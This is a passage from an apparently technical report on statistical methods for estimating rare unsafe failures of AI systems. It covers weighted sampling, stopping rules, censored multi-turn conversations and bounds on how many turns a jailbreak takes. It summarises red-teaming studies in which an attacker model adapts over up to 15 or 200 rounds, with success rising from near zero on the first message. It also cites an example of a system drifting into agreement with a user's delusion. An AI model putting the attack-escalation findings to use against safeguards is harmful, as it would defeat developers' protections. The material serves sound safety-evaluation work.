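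Noisy scores can greatly increase the variance of the estimate, even when they are correct on average. Suppose every conversation in a group has a 1% risk, but the scores put half of them at 0.01% and the other half at 1.99%. Under the square-root rule, the first half is sampled at about an eighth of the uniform rate, and each failure found there counts about 7.6 times. The estimate then has four times the variance it would have under uniform sampling. Giving the whole group one sampling rate, based on its average score, removes this increase because the individual errors cancel.

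Underestimating risk is much worse than overestimating it, which wastes some judgements on safe conversations. When a conversation that would fail is rated low-risk, it is unlikely to be sampled, and if it is sampled, it has a very large effect on the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) found the same weakness in the prediction-plus-correction estimator in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*. The estimator's variance contains the average of (outcome − prediction)²/(probability of selection), which becomes very large when a bad prediction coincides with a small probability. In a test on survey data about a presidential candidate, they trained the prediction model on too little data, and active sampling did worse than uniform sampling.

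To address this, they consider a range of designs between the active one and a uniform one, and choose the design with the lowest estimated variance. In large samples, the result is no worse than either extreme, provided that the evaluator can estimate the prediction errors well. They also add a safety margin that moves the design closer to uniform when the error estimates could be off. In the survey test, this method beat both uniform and active sampling.

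Liu and colleagues instead adopted the grouped design described in the previous section, which reduced the squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. It saved 15% to 28% of the labels across the four benchmarks, and 23% on average.

#### Comparing the two results

Both studies used MMLU-Pro, so their results on it are easier to compare than most.

| | Wu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
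| Source of the predictions | Results of about 2,200 older models on the same questions | Ten answers per question from one cheaper model |
| Weights | One for each question, limited by uniform draws | One for each of five groups |
| Predictions included in the estimate | Yes | No |
| Saving on MMLU-Pro | 1,500 queries do the work of 7,515 | 266 labels do the work of 340 |

The difference is probably due mostly to how much information each method had. Thousands of earlier results on the same questions show fairly precisely which ones are hard, while one cheaper model's uncertainty is a much weaker guide. When Wu and colleagues had no history for a benchmark, their best gain was 1.32, close to the 1.28 implied by Liu and colleagues' saving on MMLU-Pro. LURE's failure with a weak score therefore does not contradict the success of individual weights with a strong one.

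None of these studies tests rare failures in conversations. They use questions with answers that are easy to check, and accuracy or error rates far above 0.1%. Wu and colleagues say their method could apply to multi-turn tasks with a yes-or-no result, but they did not test it on any. The method would fit best where a developer runs the same simulated scenarios on every new version of a system, because results then accumulate for each scenario. Newly logged conversations have no such history, so an evaluator would have to rely on a risk score trained on earlier judgements. That is closer to Liu and colleagues' situation, where grouped weights seem safer.

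### Pilots that find no failures

The simplest adaptive design has two stages. The evaluator first judges a small pilot sample and estimates each group's standard deviation from it, then divides the rest of the budget by Neyman's rule. In the worked population, suppose the pilot uses 200 of the 1,000 judgements, split almost equally among the three groups.

At a failure rate of 0.02%, the 67 pilot conversations from the low group contain no failures 99% of the time. The group's estimated failure rate and standard deviation are then both zero. Neyman's rule multiplies the group's size, 95,000 conversations, by that standard deviation, so the group gets no more judgements. In about half of all pilots, the medium group has no failures either. The rule would then assign all 800 remaining judgements to the high group, which has only 434 unjudged conversations left.

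The table shows a typical pilot in which the medium group has one failure. The smoothed rule, explained below, avoids the zeros.

| Group | Pilot judgements | Pilot failures | Next 800, naive rule | Next 800, smoothed rule | Total, smoothed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 67 | 0 | 0 | 738 | 805 |
| Medium | 67 | 1 | 586 | 49 | 116 |
| High | 66 | 13 | 214 | 13 | 79 |

Even if the evaluator had fixed it in advance, the naive allocation would give a standard error of about 0.165 percentage points, compared with 0.128 for a uniform sample. Because the allocation depends on the pilot, the estimate is also biased, as in the example at the start of this section. If the pilot finds no failures in the low group, the group's recorded failure rate stays at zero. In the rare pilot that finds one, the group receives about 750 more judgements, which lower the recorded rate. On average, the recorded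 rate for the low group is about 0.002%, a tenth of the true rate.

Economists face the same problem in randomised experiments. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, show that allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an even split, however large the main experiment is. This happens when the groups' outcomes vary by similar amounts, or when extreme outcomes are rare but important. Failures in the low group are a severe case of the second condition. Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, simulated designs based on four published field experiments. With a pilot of 30 people, the naive rule's average loss of precision was infinite in six of nine settings, because after some pilots the rule assigned a group no further observations.

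#### Smoothing the estimated rates

The usual remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean conversation to each group before estimating its failure rate:

smoothed rate = (k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the mean of the curve that starts at Beta(1, 1) in Thompson sampling. For the low group it gives 1/69, or 1.4%, about 70 times the true rate. Overestimating is the safer error here because the large group keeps most of the budget. With the smoothed allocation, the standard error is about 0.067 percentage points, close to the minimum of 0.063.

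Pooling the two stages still leaves a small bias, about 0.003 points in this example, because the medium group's pilot results affect how many more of its conversations the evaluator judges. The evaluator can remove this bias by computing a separate weighted estimate from each stage and averaging the two in proportions fixed in advance. But with 20% for the pilot and 80% for the main stage, the standard error rises to about 0.09 points, so most evaluators would do better to accept the bias.

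A smoothing constant suited to benchmarks with common errors would lose most of the benefit of uneven sampling when failures are rare. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the true standard deviation is never more than 0.5, so the constant dominates and the allocation is nearly proportional to group size. This did no harm on MMLU-Redux, where constants from 0.5 to 1 performed almost equally well. In the worked population, the 0.75 constant would assign about 943, 50 and 7 judgements to the three groups, with a standard error of about 0.11 points.

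Yamin proposes a rule that accounts for the uncertainty directly. For two groups, it calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and uses the midpoints in Neyman's formula. In a simple version for the low group, 67 conversations without a failure give an interval of 0 to 5.4% for the failure rate, which corresponds to a standard deviation between 0 and 0.225. The midpoint is 0.11, almost the same as the 0.12 from smoothing. As the pilot grows, the interval narrows and the rule approaches Neyman allocation.

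For a total budget of n, Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly n^(2/3), or 100 out of 1,000. This comes within a constant factor of the best worst-case performance, but the evaluator cannot learn much about very rare failures from a pilot that small. In the worked example, a pilot mostly provides information about the high group.

Adaptive sampling can also improve precision only modestly if the evaluator already has sensible groups. The smoothed pilot design is somewhat more precise than the equal split in the previous section (0.078 points) but no better than Neyman allocation based on rough past failure rates (0.066), so it is worthwhile mainly when no past data exist. Adaptive sampling can help more when the evaluator suspects that the risk score misidentifies the dangerous groups.

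### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Evaluators may also want to use the results to decide when to stop the whole evaluation. (The next section covers stopping an individual conversation early.) A 95% confidence interval has its stated coverage only if the evaluator chose the sample size without looking at the results, so it loses that coverage if the evaluator checks it after every batch and stops once it is narrow enough.

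Suppose the true failure rate is 10%. The evaluator judges 50 conversations and stops if the textbook interval extends less than six percentage points either side of the estimate. Otherwise, the evaluator continues to 200. The interval is narrowest when the sample contains few failures, so the evaluator stops at 50 only after finding two or fewer. Two failures give an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, and fewer failures give one that ends even lower, so every interval reported after an early stop falls below the true rate. Early stops occur in 11% of evaluations, so the error rate is more than double the 5% the evaluator meant to allow, even before counting errors among the evaluations that continue to 200.

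Importance weights do not correct the bias from using the results to decide when to stop, because the weighted estimate is unbiased only when the number of draws is fixed in advance. The evaluator needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one after each draw, that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. The evaluator can then stop after any draw, for any reason, and the interval at that point is still valid.

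#### Dividing the error over time

An elementary construction, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses to monitor deployed models, divides the permitted 5% error among all possible sample sizes. It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of values between 0 and 1, at each n with its own small share of the error. One suitable choice is 5%/(n(n + 1)), because these shares add up to 5% over all n. The upper bound then lies

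√(ln(20n(n + 1))/(2n))

above the observed rate.

After 1,000 uniform draws, that is 9.2 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a Hoeffding bound at a sample size fixed in advance. Even the fixed-size bound is much looser than the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% when none of 1,000 conversations fails. Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it allows for the largest possible variance, and rare failures have very little variance.

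#### Betting against a failure rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed a much sharper method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). For each possible failure rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that m is the true rate. After each draw, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(x − m),

where x is the outcome and λ is the size and direction of the bet, chosen before the draw and small enough that the wealth can never become negative. If m is correct, the game is fair. A result called Ville's inequality states that the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 in a fair game is at most 5%. The confidence sequence therefore consists of all the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars.

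The method gives the rule of three if the gambler stakes everything on the next conversation being clean. Each clean conversation then multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − m), so after n clean conversations the wealth reaches 20 dollars for every m above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. As long as no failure has occurred, the rule-of-three bound therefore holds at every sample size, and the evaluator can stop at any time.

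However, the first failure bankrupts this gambler, and the bound can never improve again. A gambler who stakes half their wealth each time can keep betting after a failure, but the bound for a sample with no failures is about 6/n. After 1,000 conversations, the bound is 0.6% with no failures and 0.74% with one. The exact one-sided bounds for a sample size fixed in advance are lower, at 0.3% and 0.47%, because they don't have to remain valid when sampling can stop at any time. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) averages the wealth of gamblers with many different stakes, so no single stake has to be chosen. This requires little computation when outcomes are only 0 or 1.

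#### Confidence sequences with uneven sampling

Betting also works with adaptive, weighted draws, because the game is fair whenever the next weighted outcome averages m given the past. But the gambler must bet more cautiously when weights can be large. If a failure can count up to w times as much as it would under uniform sampling, betting the maximum on every conversation being clean gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3w/n after n clean draws. With 1,000 draws, this is 0.6% when half the draws are uniform (w = 2) and 6% when only 5% are (w = 20).

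Hsu and Shekhar observed this effect in simulations with 500 benchmark questions (*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). They used the setup of Wu and colleagues and chose questions to make the gambler's wealth grow as fast as possible. Even when the method had the true probability of a correct answer to every question, the betting intervals shrank much more slowly than under uniform sampling, because some questions had very small chances of selection. A second construction, based on likelihood ratios, was less sensitive to small selection probabilities but more sensitive to bad predictions. No sampling rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

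These results are preliminary, and the simulations stopped at interval widths of 5 to 15 percentage points, far too wide for rare failures. An evaluator with 1,000 judgements may find a few planned checks more practical than a confidence sequence. If the evaluator computes a 99% interval after every 200 judgements, the chance that any of the five intervals misses the true failure rate is at most 5%, provided each interval has at least 99% coverage. Exact binomial intervals meet that condition for uniform samples, but the textbook interval does not when failures are rare.

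## Deciding how many turns to run

When an evaluator generates new conversations, every turn costs money, so the same budget can pay for many short conversations or fewer long ones. Running many short conversations covers more openings, which makes an estimate more precise. But some failures appear only late, and a run that ends at turn 5 would miss one that first appears at turn 15.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark in which one AI model attacks another over several rounds, illustrates how much short runs can miss. In its 21 scenarios, 0–1% of attacks succeeded on the attacker's first message, but 8.3–19.0% succeeded within 15 rounds. The defending models had no memory of earlier rounds, so the increase comes from extra attempts and from the attacker adapting to earlier replies. A system that remembers the conversation could also drift into bad behaviour as it goes on, which this benchmark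 does not measure.

Tests of what AI agents can do have a similar problem. According to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), fixed-budget evaluations can systematically underestimate the most advanced agents.

### Time to failure and censoring

The *time to failure*, T, is the number of the turn in which a conversation first fails, or infinity if it never fails. A claim about generated conversations needs a horizon. If the horizon is 20 turns, for example, the failure rate is the probability that T is at most 20.

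The number of turns to run should reflect how long real conversations last. Suppose 3% of conversations fail by turn 5 and another 2% would fail between turns 6 and 20, so the failure rate over 20 turns is 5%. If half of real users leave after turn 5, and leaving is unrelated to risk, the rate in real use is 3% + ½ × 2% = 4%. The assumption that leaving is unrelated to risk matters because people in distress may well stay longer than others.

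*Censoring* means stopping a conversation before it is known whether or when it would have failed. The term comes from medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the trial ends. If the evaluator stops a conversation after five turns without a failure, we know only that T is greater than 5. But a logged conversation that a real user ended after five turns is complete if the claim is about real use, because there was no sixth turn in which it could fail.

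It is easy to make two mistakes with censored conversations. For example, an evaluator might run 2,000 conversations with the failure rates above to turn 5, then continue a random quarter of those that have not failed. On average, 60 conversations fail by turn 5, and the 485 that continue include 10 of the 40 that would fail after turn 5.

- Counting the stopped conversations as safe gives 70 failures in 2,000 conversations, or 3.5%. This is too low, because 30 of the stopped conversations would have failed later.
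- Discarding the stopped conversations gives 70 failures in 545, or 12.8%. This is far too high, because all the early failures stay in the data while three-quarters of the other conversations disappear.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, a standard tool in medical research, avoids both mistakes. For each turn, it estimates the *hazard*, which is the chance that a conversation fails at that turn if it has not failed before. It uses only the conversations still running at that point. Multiplying the chances of getting through each turn gives the share of conversations that have not yet failed. In the example, 97% get through turn 5 and ten of the 485 continued conversations fail later, so the estimated failure rate is

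1 − 0.97 × (1 − 10/485) = 5.0%.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used Kaplan–Meier curves to study AI agents that could either claim a reward or keep waiting for up to 20 steps. The event was the first claim, and an agent that never claimed was censored at step 20. The study covered 84,540 runs and eight families of models. To compare conditions, such as whether the agent acted in public or in private, Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the hazard,

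log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α_t + X·β,

where h(t) is the hazard at step t, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and β measures how much the conditions X raise or lower the hazard. An evaluator could use the same model to see at which turns failures become more likely, and choose a horizon accordingly.

All the runs in that study had the same turn limit. An evaluator who instead continues risky conversations more often than safe ones cannot use the plain Kaplan–Meier estimate, because the conversations still running no longer represent the ones the evaluator stopped.

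### Weighting by the chance of continuing

To correct for this, the evaluator can decide at random whether to continue, with a known probability of continuing, and weight late failures by the inverse of that probability. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting*. It works like the earlier weighting of logged conversations, which used the probability of selection.

For a given conversation, let E be 1 if it fails by turn 5, and let L be 1 if it would first fail between turns 6 and 20. Let R be 1 if the evaluator continues it past turn 5, which happens with probability c. The conversation contributes

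E + R × L/c

to the estimate. An early failure counts once. A late failure counts 1/c times if the evaluator sees it and nothing otherwise. Since R averages c, the contribution averages E + L, which is 1 for a conversation that would fail by turn 20 and 0 for any other. The mean contribution over all the conversations is therefore an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

The probability c can differ between conversations and can depend on anything that has happened so far, but the random decision must not depend on what would happen later. A computer's random draw meets this condition, but runs that stop for reasons outside the evaluator's control may not. If a simulated user tends to give up just before the system would have failed, or if the longest and most hostile exchanges exceed a length limit, the recorded probabilities and the weights based on them are wrong.

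The variance shows what the weights cost. Write e and l for the probabilities of an early and a late failure, and p for their sum. No conversation has both E = 1 and L = 1, so the average square of the contribution is e + l/c. With n conversations, the standard error is

√((e + l/c − p²)/n).

A smaller c saves turns and so allows a larger n, but it also inflates the term for late failures.

### Many short conversations or fewer long ones

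Suppose the budget is 17,500 generated turns, with e = 3% and l = 2% as before. For simplicity, the turn counts below assume that every conversation runs to its planned length, even if it fails early.

If the evaluator used the whole budget on short runs of five turns, they could run 3,500 conversations, with a standard error of only 0.29 percentage points. But the estimate would average 3%, about seven standard errors below the true rate of 5%.

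Running 875 conversations to turn 20 removes this bias, and the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/875), or 0.74 points. Alternatively, the evaluator could run 2,000 conversations to turn 5 and continue a random quarter of them. This uses 10,000 turns for the first stage and 500 × 15 = 7,500 for the second. The standard error is

√((0.03 + 0.02/0.25 − 0.0025)/2,000) = 0.73 points,

which is almost no improvement. The evaluator starts more than twice as many conversations, but sees only ten late failures instead of 17.5, and each of them counts four times.

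A better choice of c helps a little. If the early part of a conversation costs a turns and the late part costs b, the standard error for a fixed budget is smallest when

c = √(a × l/(b × (e − p²))),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When failures are rare, p² is negligible and c is close to the square root of the ratio between late failures per turn and early failures per turn. Late turns that are as risky as early ones are therefore worth running every time. In the example, late turns are less than a quarter as risky, and the formula gives c = 0.49. Starting 1,400 conversations and continuing half of them gives a standard error of 0.69 points.

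The evaluator gains more by choosing which conversations to continue. Suppose a *monitor*, a program that takes little compute, reads the first five turns and flags 20% of the conversations. Of the flagged conversations, 8% fail late, compared with 0.5% of the rest. The best probability of continuing a conversation is proportional to the square root of its risk of failing late, as with the risk scores for logged conversations. The flagged conversations have 16 times the risk, so they should be four times as likely to continue. Continuing 62.5% of the flagged conversations and 15.6% of the others uses the same 7,500 turns and reduces the standard error to 0.63 points.

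| Design (17,500 turns) | Conversations started | Early failures seen | Late failures seen | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all to turn 20 | 875 | 26 | 17.5 | 0.74 |
| Continue a random quarter | 2,000 | 60 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Continue a random half | 1,400 | 42 | 14 | 0.69 |
| Continue 62.5% of flagged, 15.6% of others | 2,000 | 60 | 21 | 0.63 |
| Continue all flagged, a quarter of others | 1,590 | 48 | 27 | 0.61 |

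The last design is the best of the five and is easy to run. It records the most late failures, which matters to an evaluator looking for kinds of failure that occur only in long conversations. Full-length runs would need about 45% more turns to match its standard error.

These gains depend on the monitor flagging conversations that are more likely to fail late. If flagged conversations were no more likely to fail late than others, continuing 62.5% of them and 15.6% of the others would still give an unbiased estimate, but the standard error would rise to 0.83 points, higher than from running every conversation in full. The gains also depend on generating turns taking up most of the budget. In the second and fourth designs, the judge has to check 2,000 conversations at turn 5 and then read the rest of those that continue. If judging uses much more of the budget than generating, running 875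 complete conversations may be better.

An evaluator can also copy a promising partial conversation and continue each copy separately, which the next section covers.

### A lower bound on the time to failure

A failure rate describes a whole set of conversations, but some evaluators want a prediction for each prompt, such as how many times someone could use it before the system produces something unsafe. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They define T as the number of responses a model generates to one prompt until the first unsafe one. T counts repeated responses rather than conversation turns, but the method could also be used to count turns because it allows each response to depend on the earlier ones.

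The method produces a *lower predictive bound* on T, the number of attempts it takes to get the first unsafe response. T should reach or exceed this bound for, say, 90% of prompts. If each attempt at a prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing an unsafe response, the ideal 90% bound is 106, because the chance of an unsafe response in the first 105 attempts is just under 10%. The average T for such a prompt is much higher, at 1,000 attempts.

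A model can predict such bounds, but its predictions may be wrong. Davidov and colleagues therefore check them on a separate set of calibration prompts:

1. The model predicts a range of possible bounds for each prompt, from cautious to bold.
2. For each calibration prompt, a random draw with a known probability π decides whether to test it. If so, the evaluator generates responses until one is unsafe or the number reaches a limit set by a fairly bold prediction. Otherwise, the evaluator generates none.
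3. For each level of boldness, the evaluator estimates how often T falls below the bound, counting each observed error 1/π times.
4. The evaluator uses the boldest level for which the estimated error rate, at that level and all more cautious ones, is at most 10%.

The all-or-nothing test in the second step avoids wasting responses. If a bound is 200 and the evaluator stops after 50 safe responses, the evaluator can't tell whether the bound was right, and the 50 responses add nothing to the estimate.

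The budget determines the probabilities. If every bound has the same chance of being wrong, the variance of the estimated error rate grows in a straight line with the average weight, so Davidov and colleagues minimise the average of 1/π. As in the cost-adjusted rule for logged conversations, each probability should fall with the square root of the cost. For a prompt with a limit of f responses,

π is proportional to 1/√f,

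with π capped at 1. A prompt with a limit of 400 is therefore half as likely to be tested as one with a limit of 100.

#### The guarantee and its assumptions

With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, the share of future prompts for which the bound holds is at least

1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n),

where 1 − α is the target, n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. This holds for any language model and however bad the predictions are, although bad predictions lead to bounds that are less useful.

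The final term can be large. With 1,000 calibration prompts, a maximum weight γ of 2 and δ = 5%, a target of 90% guarantees only about 70%. To limit γ, Davidov and colleagues cap every limit at M responses, which keeps the weights at or below the larger of 1 and nM/B, where B is the total budget of responses. The cap also prevents any bound from exceeding M, even for a prompt that is almost perfectly safe.

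The guarantee requires the calibration prompts and the future prompts to be independent draws from the same distribution. The evaluator must also fix each prompt's limit without looking at the responses. If the evaluator extended the runs that seemed to be getting worse, the recorded probabilities would no longer match the actual ones.

#### Results on toxic completions

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. They gave the first half of each sentence to a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and used an automatic classifier to decide whether the completion was toxic. The target for interval coverage was 90%. The model's uncorrected bounds were too cautious, and a simple design with random limits that ignored the prompt gave invalid and unstable bounds when the budget was small. The optimised design's coverage was close to the target at every budget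 from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt, and its bounds became longer, and so more informative, as the budget grew.

With about 19,900 calibration prompts and a maximum weight of 2, the formula guarantees only 85.6% at δ = 5%, so the method did better than its guarantee. However, training the prediction model took roughly 25 million responses, 500 for each of about 50,000 other prompts, and the budget that the method optimises excludes them. An evaluator who has to pay for that training would find the method much less economical than the per-prompt budgets suggest.

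### Moving the budget during a conversation

Davidov and colleagues use only the prompt to set the limit. In a conversation, the first few replies often provide much more information than the prompt. A conversation in which the system has started to agree with a user's delusion at turn 5 is worth running for more turns than one that is still about a recipe.

*How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents DAPRO, a method that reallocates the budget while conversations are running. A *jailbreak* is a message or series of messages that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. DAPRO bounds the number of turns this takes and gives unbiased estimates of how often it happens.

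If the evaluator extends conversations that look dangerous, the longest conversations are also the ones most likely to fail soon, even among those with the same opening. Fixed limits avoid this dependence, and a weight based only on the opening cannot correct for it. The evaluator needs the chance of continuing at every decision, given the conversation so far, and must weight each result by one divided by the product of these chances. If a conversation had a 50% chance of continuing at turn 5 and an 80% chance at turn 10, its chance of reaching turn 11 was 40%, so a failure at turn 12 counts 2.5 times.

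We can show why this works by going backwards from the last random decision. Dividing by the chance of continuing there makes the expected contribution the same as if the conversation had certainly continued. The same is then true of the decision before it, and so on back to the first turn. But the weights can grow quickly. Five decisions with a 50% chance of continuing at each leave only a 3% chance of reaching the end, so a failure there counts 32 times. An evaluator who wants several decision points should therefore keep most of the chances close to 1.

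Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) generated the conversations in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* by following the procedure of the two earlier papers. They started with 10,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset and 10,000 ordinary tasks with instructions that a program can check. Qwen 2.5 14B repeatedly rewrites its message in response to the target model's replies, trying to jailbreak the target on the harmful prompts and to help the target follow the instructions on the ordinary tasks. They used four target models, and conversations can last up to 200 turns.

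Lotan and colleagues trained a predictor on the instruction-following conversations. It uses the conversation so far to estimate the probability that the event will happen at each later turn. An evaluator could use these predictions to decide which conversations to continue. But a jailbreak rate from such data describes one persistent attacker, and the rate could be very different for another attacker or an ordinary user.

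### A stream of agent tasks

DAPRO and the method of Davidov and colleagues use separate calibration data. Lotan and colleagues' method, PROBE, instead learns from tasks as they arrive, such as employees' requests for an AI agent to fix software. Before each task, it gives an *upper* bound on the number of steps the agent will need to succeed. A step might be one tool call or one round of editing and testing.

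Users often stop an agent before it succeeds, which leaves it unclear whether the bound was right. PROBE's answer is to continue some of the stopped runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the environment where the agent cannot affect the user's work:

1. PROBE gives an upper bound of U steps for the new task.
2. The user runs the agent and may stop it early.
3. If the run has stopped before U without success, PROBE continues it in the sandbox with probability π, until the agent succeeds or the run reaches U.
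4. PROBE raises future bounds if the agent had not succeeded by U, and lowers them if it had.

The feedback in the last step has to allow for the runs that nobody continued. PROBE uses a model's predicted probability of error, ρ, for those runs. When it does continue a run, it uses

ρ + (error − ρ)/π,

where the error is 1 if the agent had not succeeded by U and 0 if it had. This is the prediction-plus-correction formula from the previous section. PROBE chooses π to keep interval coverage close to the target while holding the expected number of extra steps within a budget. Steps that it does not use on one task remain available for later ones.

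#### What PROBE guarantees

PROBE's guarantee applies to the average over the stream. It requires a minimum chance of continuing, g, and a reliable check of whether the agent has succeeded. Tasks don't have to be independent or come from an unchanging distribution, which is an advantage over methods that need a fixed calibration set.

The guaranteed level is 90%, or whatever the target is, minus several terms that depend on the data and the length of the stream. One of these terms is approximately

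√(2 ln(1/δ)/(g × number of tasks)).

With 1,000 tasks, g = 10% and δ = 5%, this alone is 24 percentage points, and it falls to 2.4 points after 100,000 tasks. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the guarantee for streams of ordinary length.

#### Results

Lotan and colleagues tested PROBE on software tasks, document searches and instruction-following conversations. The table shows results for the software tasks, with a budget of 15 steps per task and ten repetitions of 1,000 tasks. The two middle rows show a simpler method that uses weighted errors without predictions.

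| Method | Tasks finished within the bound (target 90%) | Average bound (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected predictions | 81.7% | 80 |
| Weighted errors | 84.2% | 85 |
| Weighted errors, with every skipped run also counted as an error | 97.4% | 258 |
| PROBE | 89.5% | 113 |

The simpler method fell short of the target because the implementation capped the large corrections that rare, heavily weighted errors should have caused. Counting every skipped run as an error more than made up for the shortfall but tripled the average bound. PROBE came close to the target with bounds less than half as long.

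Lotan and colleagues set the length of the user's own run to zero in every experiment, so PROBE decided only whether to run each task from the start. They therefore did not test an important part of the design, continuing stopped runs in a sandbox, where the environment may have changed since the user left. Only the instruction-following test measured the time until an agent met its goal. For the software tasks, the outcome was the number of entries in the agent's log, whether or not the agent had fixed the problem, and for the document searches it was the number of relevant documents.

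### What a bound says about one conversation

Lotan and colleagues note that the same approach could apply to harmful events, so an evaluator might use any of these methods to make a statement such as "with 90% confidence, this conversation will not fail before turn 12". The 90% describes how often such bounds hold across many conversations, not the probability that this particular conversation will reach turn 12 safely.

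For instance, the bounds could hold in 98% of conversations about everyday topics but only 18% of conversations about self-harm. If one conversation in ten is about self-harm, the bounds hold in 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90% of conversations overall, which meets the guarantee. Davidov and colleagues also warn that an evaluator cannot select the prompts with especially low or high bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds hold. An evaluator who needs a guarantee for conversations about self-harm has to calibrate on enough of them.

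A lower bound of 12 also does not mean that a failure is likely at turn 13, or that one will ever happen, since it could come from a model that sets conservative bounds. A lower bound of 1 is always correct because no conversation can fail before its first turn, so evaluators should report how large the bounds are as well as how often they hold. Similarly, a very large upper bound on time to success will nearly always be correct if the agent eventually succeeds. If the agent can never complete the task, no finite upper bound is correct.

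Rare failures are a more basic problem. In the example with 17,500 turns, 95% of conversations get through all 20 turns without failing. "No failure within 20 turns" is therefore a valid 90% bound for every conversation, without any model or calibration, but it gives no information about the 5% that fail. For the worked population, where 0.164% of conversations fail, an informative bound would have to hold more than 99.8% of the time. Under Davidov and colleagues' formula, reducing the final term to 0.1 percentage points takes about 21 million calibration prompts, even with no weighting. These bounds are better suited to stress tests and agent tasks, where the event is common, than to failures in everyday use, for which the weighted failure rate is more useful.

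### When the chance of continuing is close to zero

All these methods divide by the chance of continuing, so a very small chance can make the estimate unreliable. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example of 2,000 conversations with a monitor continues all the flagged ones but only 1% of the others. About eight of the unflagged conversations would fail late if continued, and the evaluator has a 92% chance of seeing none of them. The estimate is then about 0.4 points too low on average. If the evaluator does see one, that failure counts 100 times and adds five percentage points, doubling the estimated failure rate. The standard error is 1.49 points, about twice that of running 875 conversations in full.

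The usual protection is to give every conversation a minimum chance of continuing, however safe it looks. Lotan and colleagues suggest using a small pilot to set this minimum so that it uses only a chosen share of the budget. For example, if an average run needs 100 extra steps and the minimum may use half of a budget of 15 steps per task, the minimum chance is 7.5%. A higher minimum keeps the weights smaller but leaves fewer steps for the runs that look most informative. Davidov and colleagues face a similar choice with their cap. In their simulations, allowing larger weights produced longer bounds but made interval coverage more variable.

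If a conversation has zero chance of being continued, no weight can correct for the missing turns. This happens when an evaluator always stops conversations that the monitor does not flag, or when a strict budget runs out partway through. When the budget runs out, Lotan and colleagues advise against recording the missing result as zero. Their strict-budget version of PROBE instead stops updating its bounds and makes no claim about the remaining tasks.

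An evaluator who never continues unflagged conversations has to narrow the claim in the same way. In the example, the results would support an estimate that 4.6% of conversations fail either by turn 5 or, if the monitor flags them, by turn 20. Running more conversations this way would still provide no information about late failures in the other 80%.

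## Generating riskier conversations and correcting for it

Stopping some conversations early saves turns, but it does not make failures more common. If one in 100,000 generated conversations fails, a sample of 10,000 will contain no failures about 90% of the time. When generating conversations, the evaluator can change the simulated user or the AI system so that failures happen more often, then correct the estimate for the change.

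### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Let P(c) be the probability of conversation c under the target distribution, in which the intended users talk to the unmodified system. The evaluator instead generates conversations from a *proposal distribution*, which produces c with probability Q(c) and fails more often. The failure rate is an average over the target distribution, but multiplying and dividing by Q(c) turns it into an average over the proposal:

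p = Σ P(c) × b(c) = Σ Q(c) × [P(c)/Q(c)] × b(c),

where the sums run over all possible conversations and b(c) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With n conversations from the proposal, the estimate is therefore

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(c) × b(c), with w(c) = P(c)/Q(c).

Statisticians call the weight w(c) the *likelihood ratio*. A failure that is 50 times as likely under the proposal as under the target counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator for logged conversations is the special case in which P(c) is 1/N. The estimate is unbiased only if every failure that can occur under the target can also occur under the proposal.

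This is practical for language models because they calculate a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of the whole reply.

Research on rare outputs of language models largely goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025). Wu and Hilton asked how often a random input makes a model produce one particular token, and noted that n direct samples are poor at detecting probabilities below 1/n. They tried two other methods. The first was importance sampling, which has to find inputs that trigger the token. The second fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculates the probability from that, without needing any input that triggers the token.

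### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the target distribution restricted to failures,

Q*(c) = P(c) × b(c)/p.

The ideal proposal distribution generates only failures, in the same proportions as the target distribution. Every importance weight then equals the failure rate, p, so a single conversation gives p exactly.

Nobody can use this proposal directly, because its formula contains p, the quantity the evaluator wants to know. To generate text from it, the evaluator would also need to know, at every token, how likely each continuation is to end in failure. Before the first token, the chance of an eventual failure is p. Checking every continuation is impractical. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that even GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, can produce about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of ten tokens.

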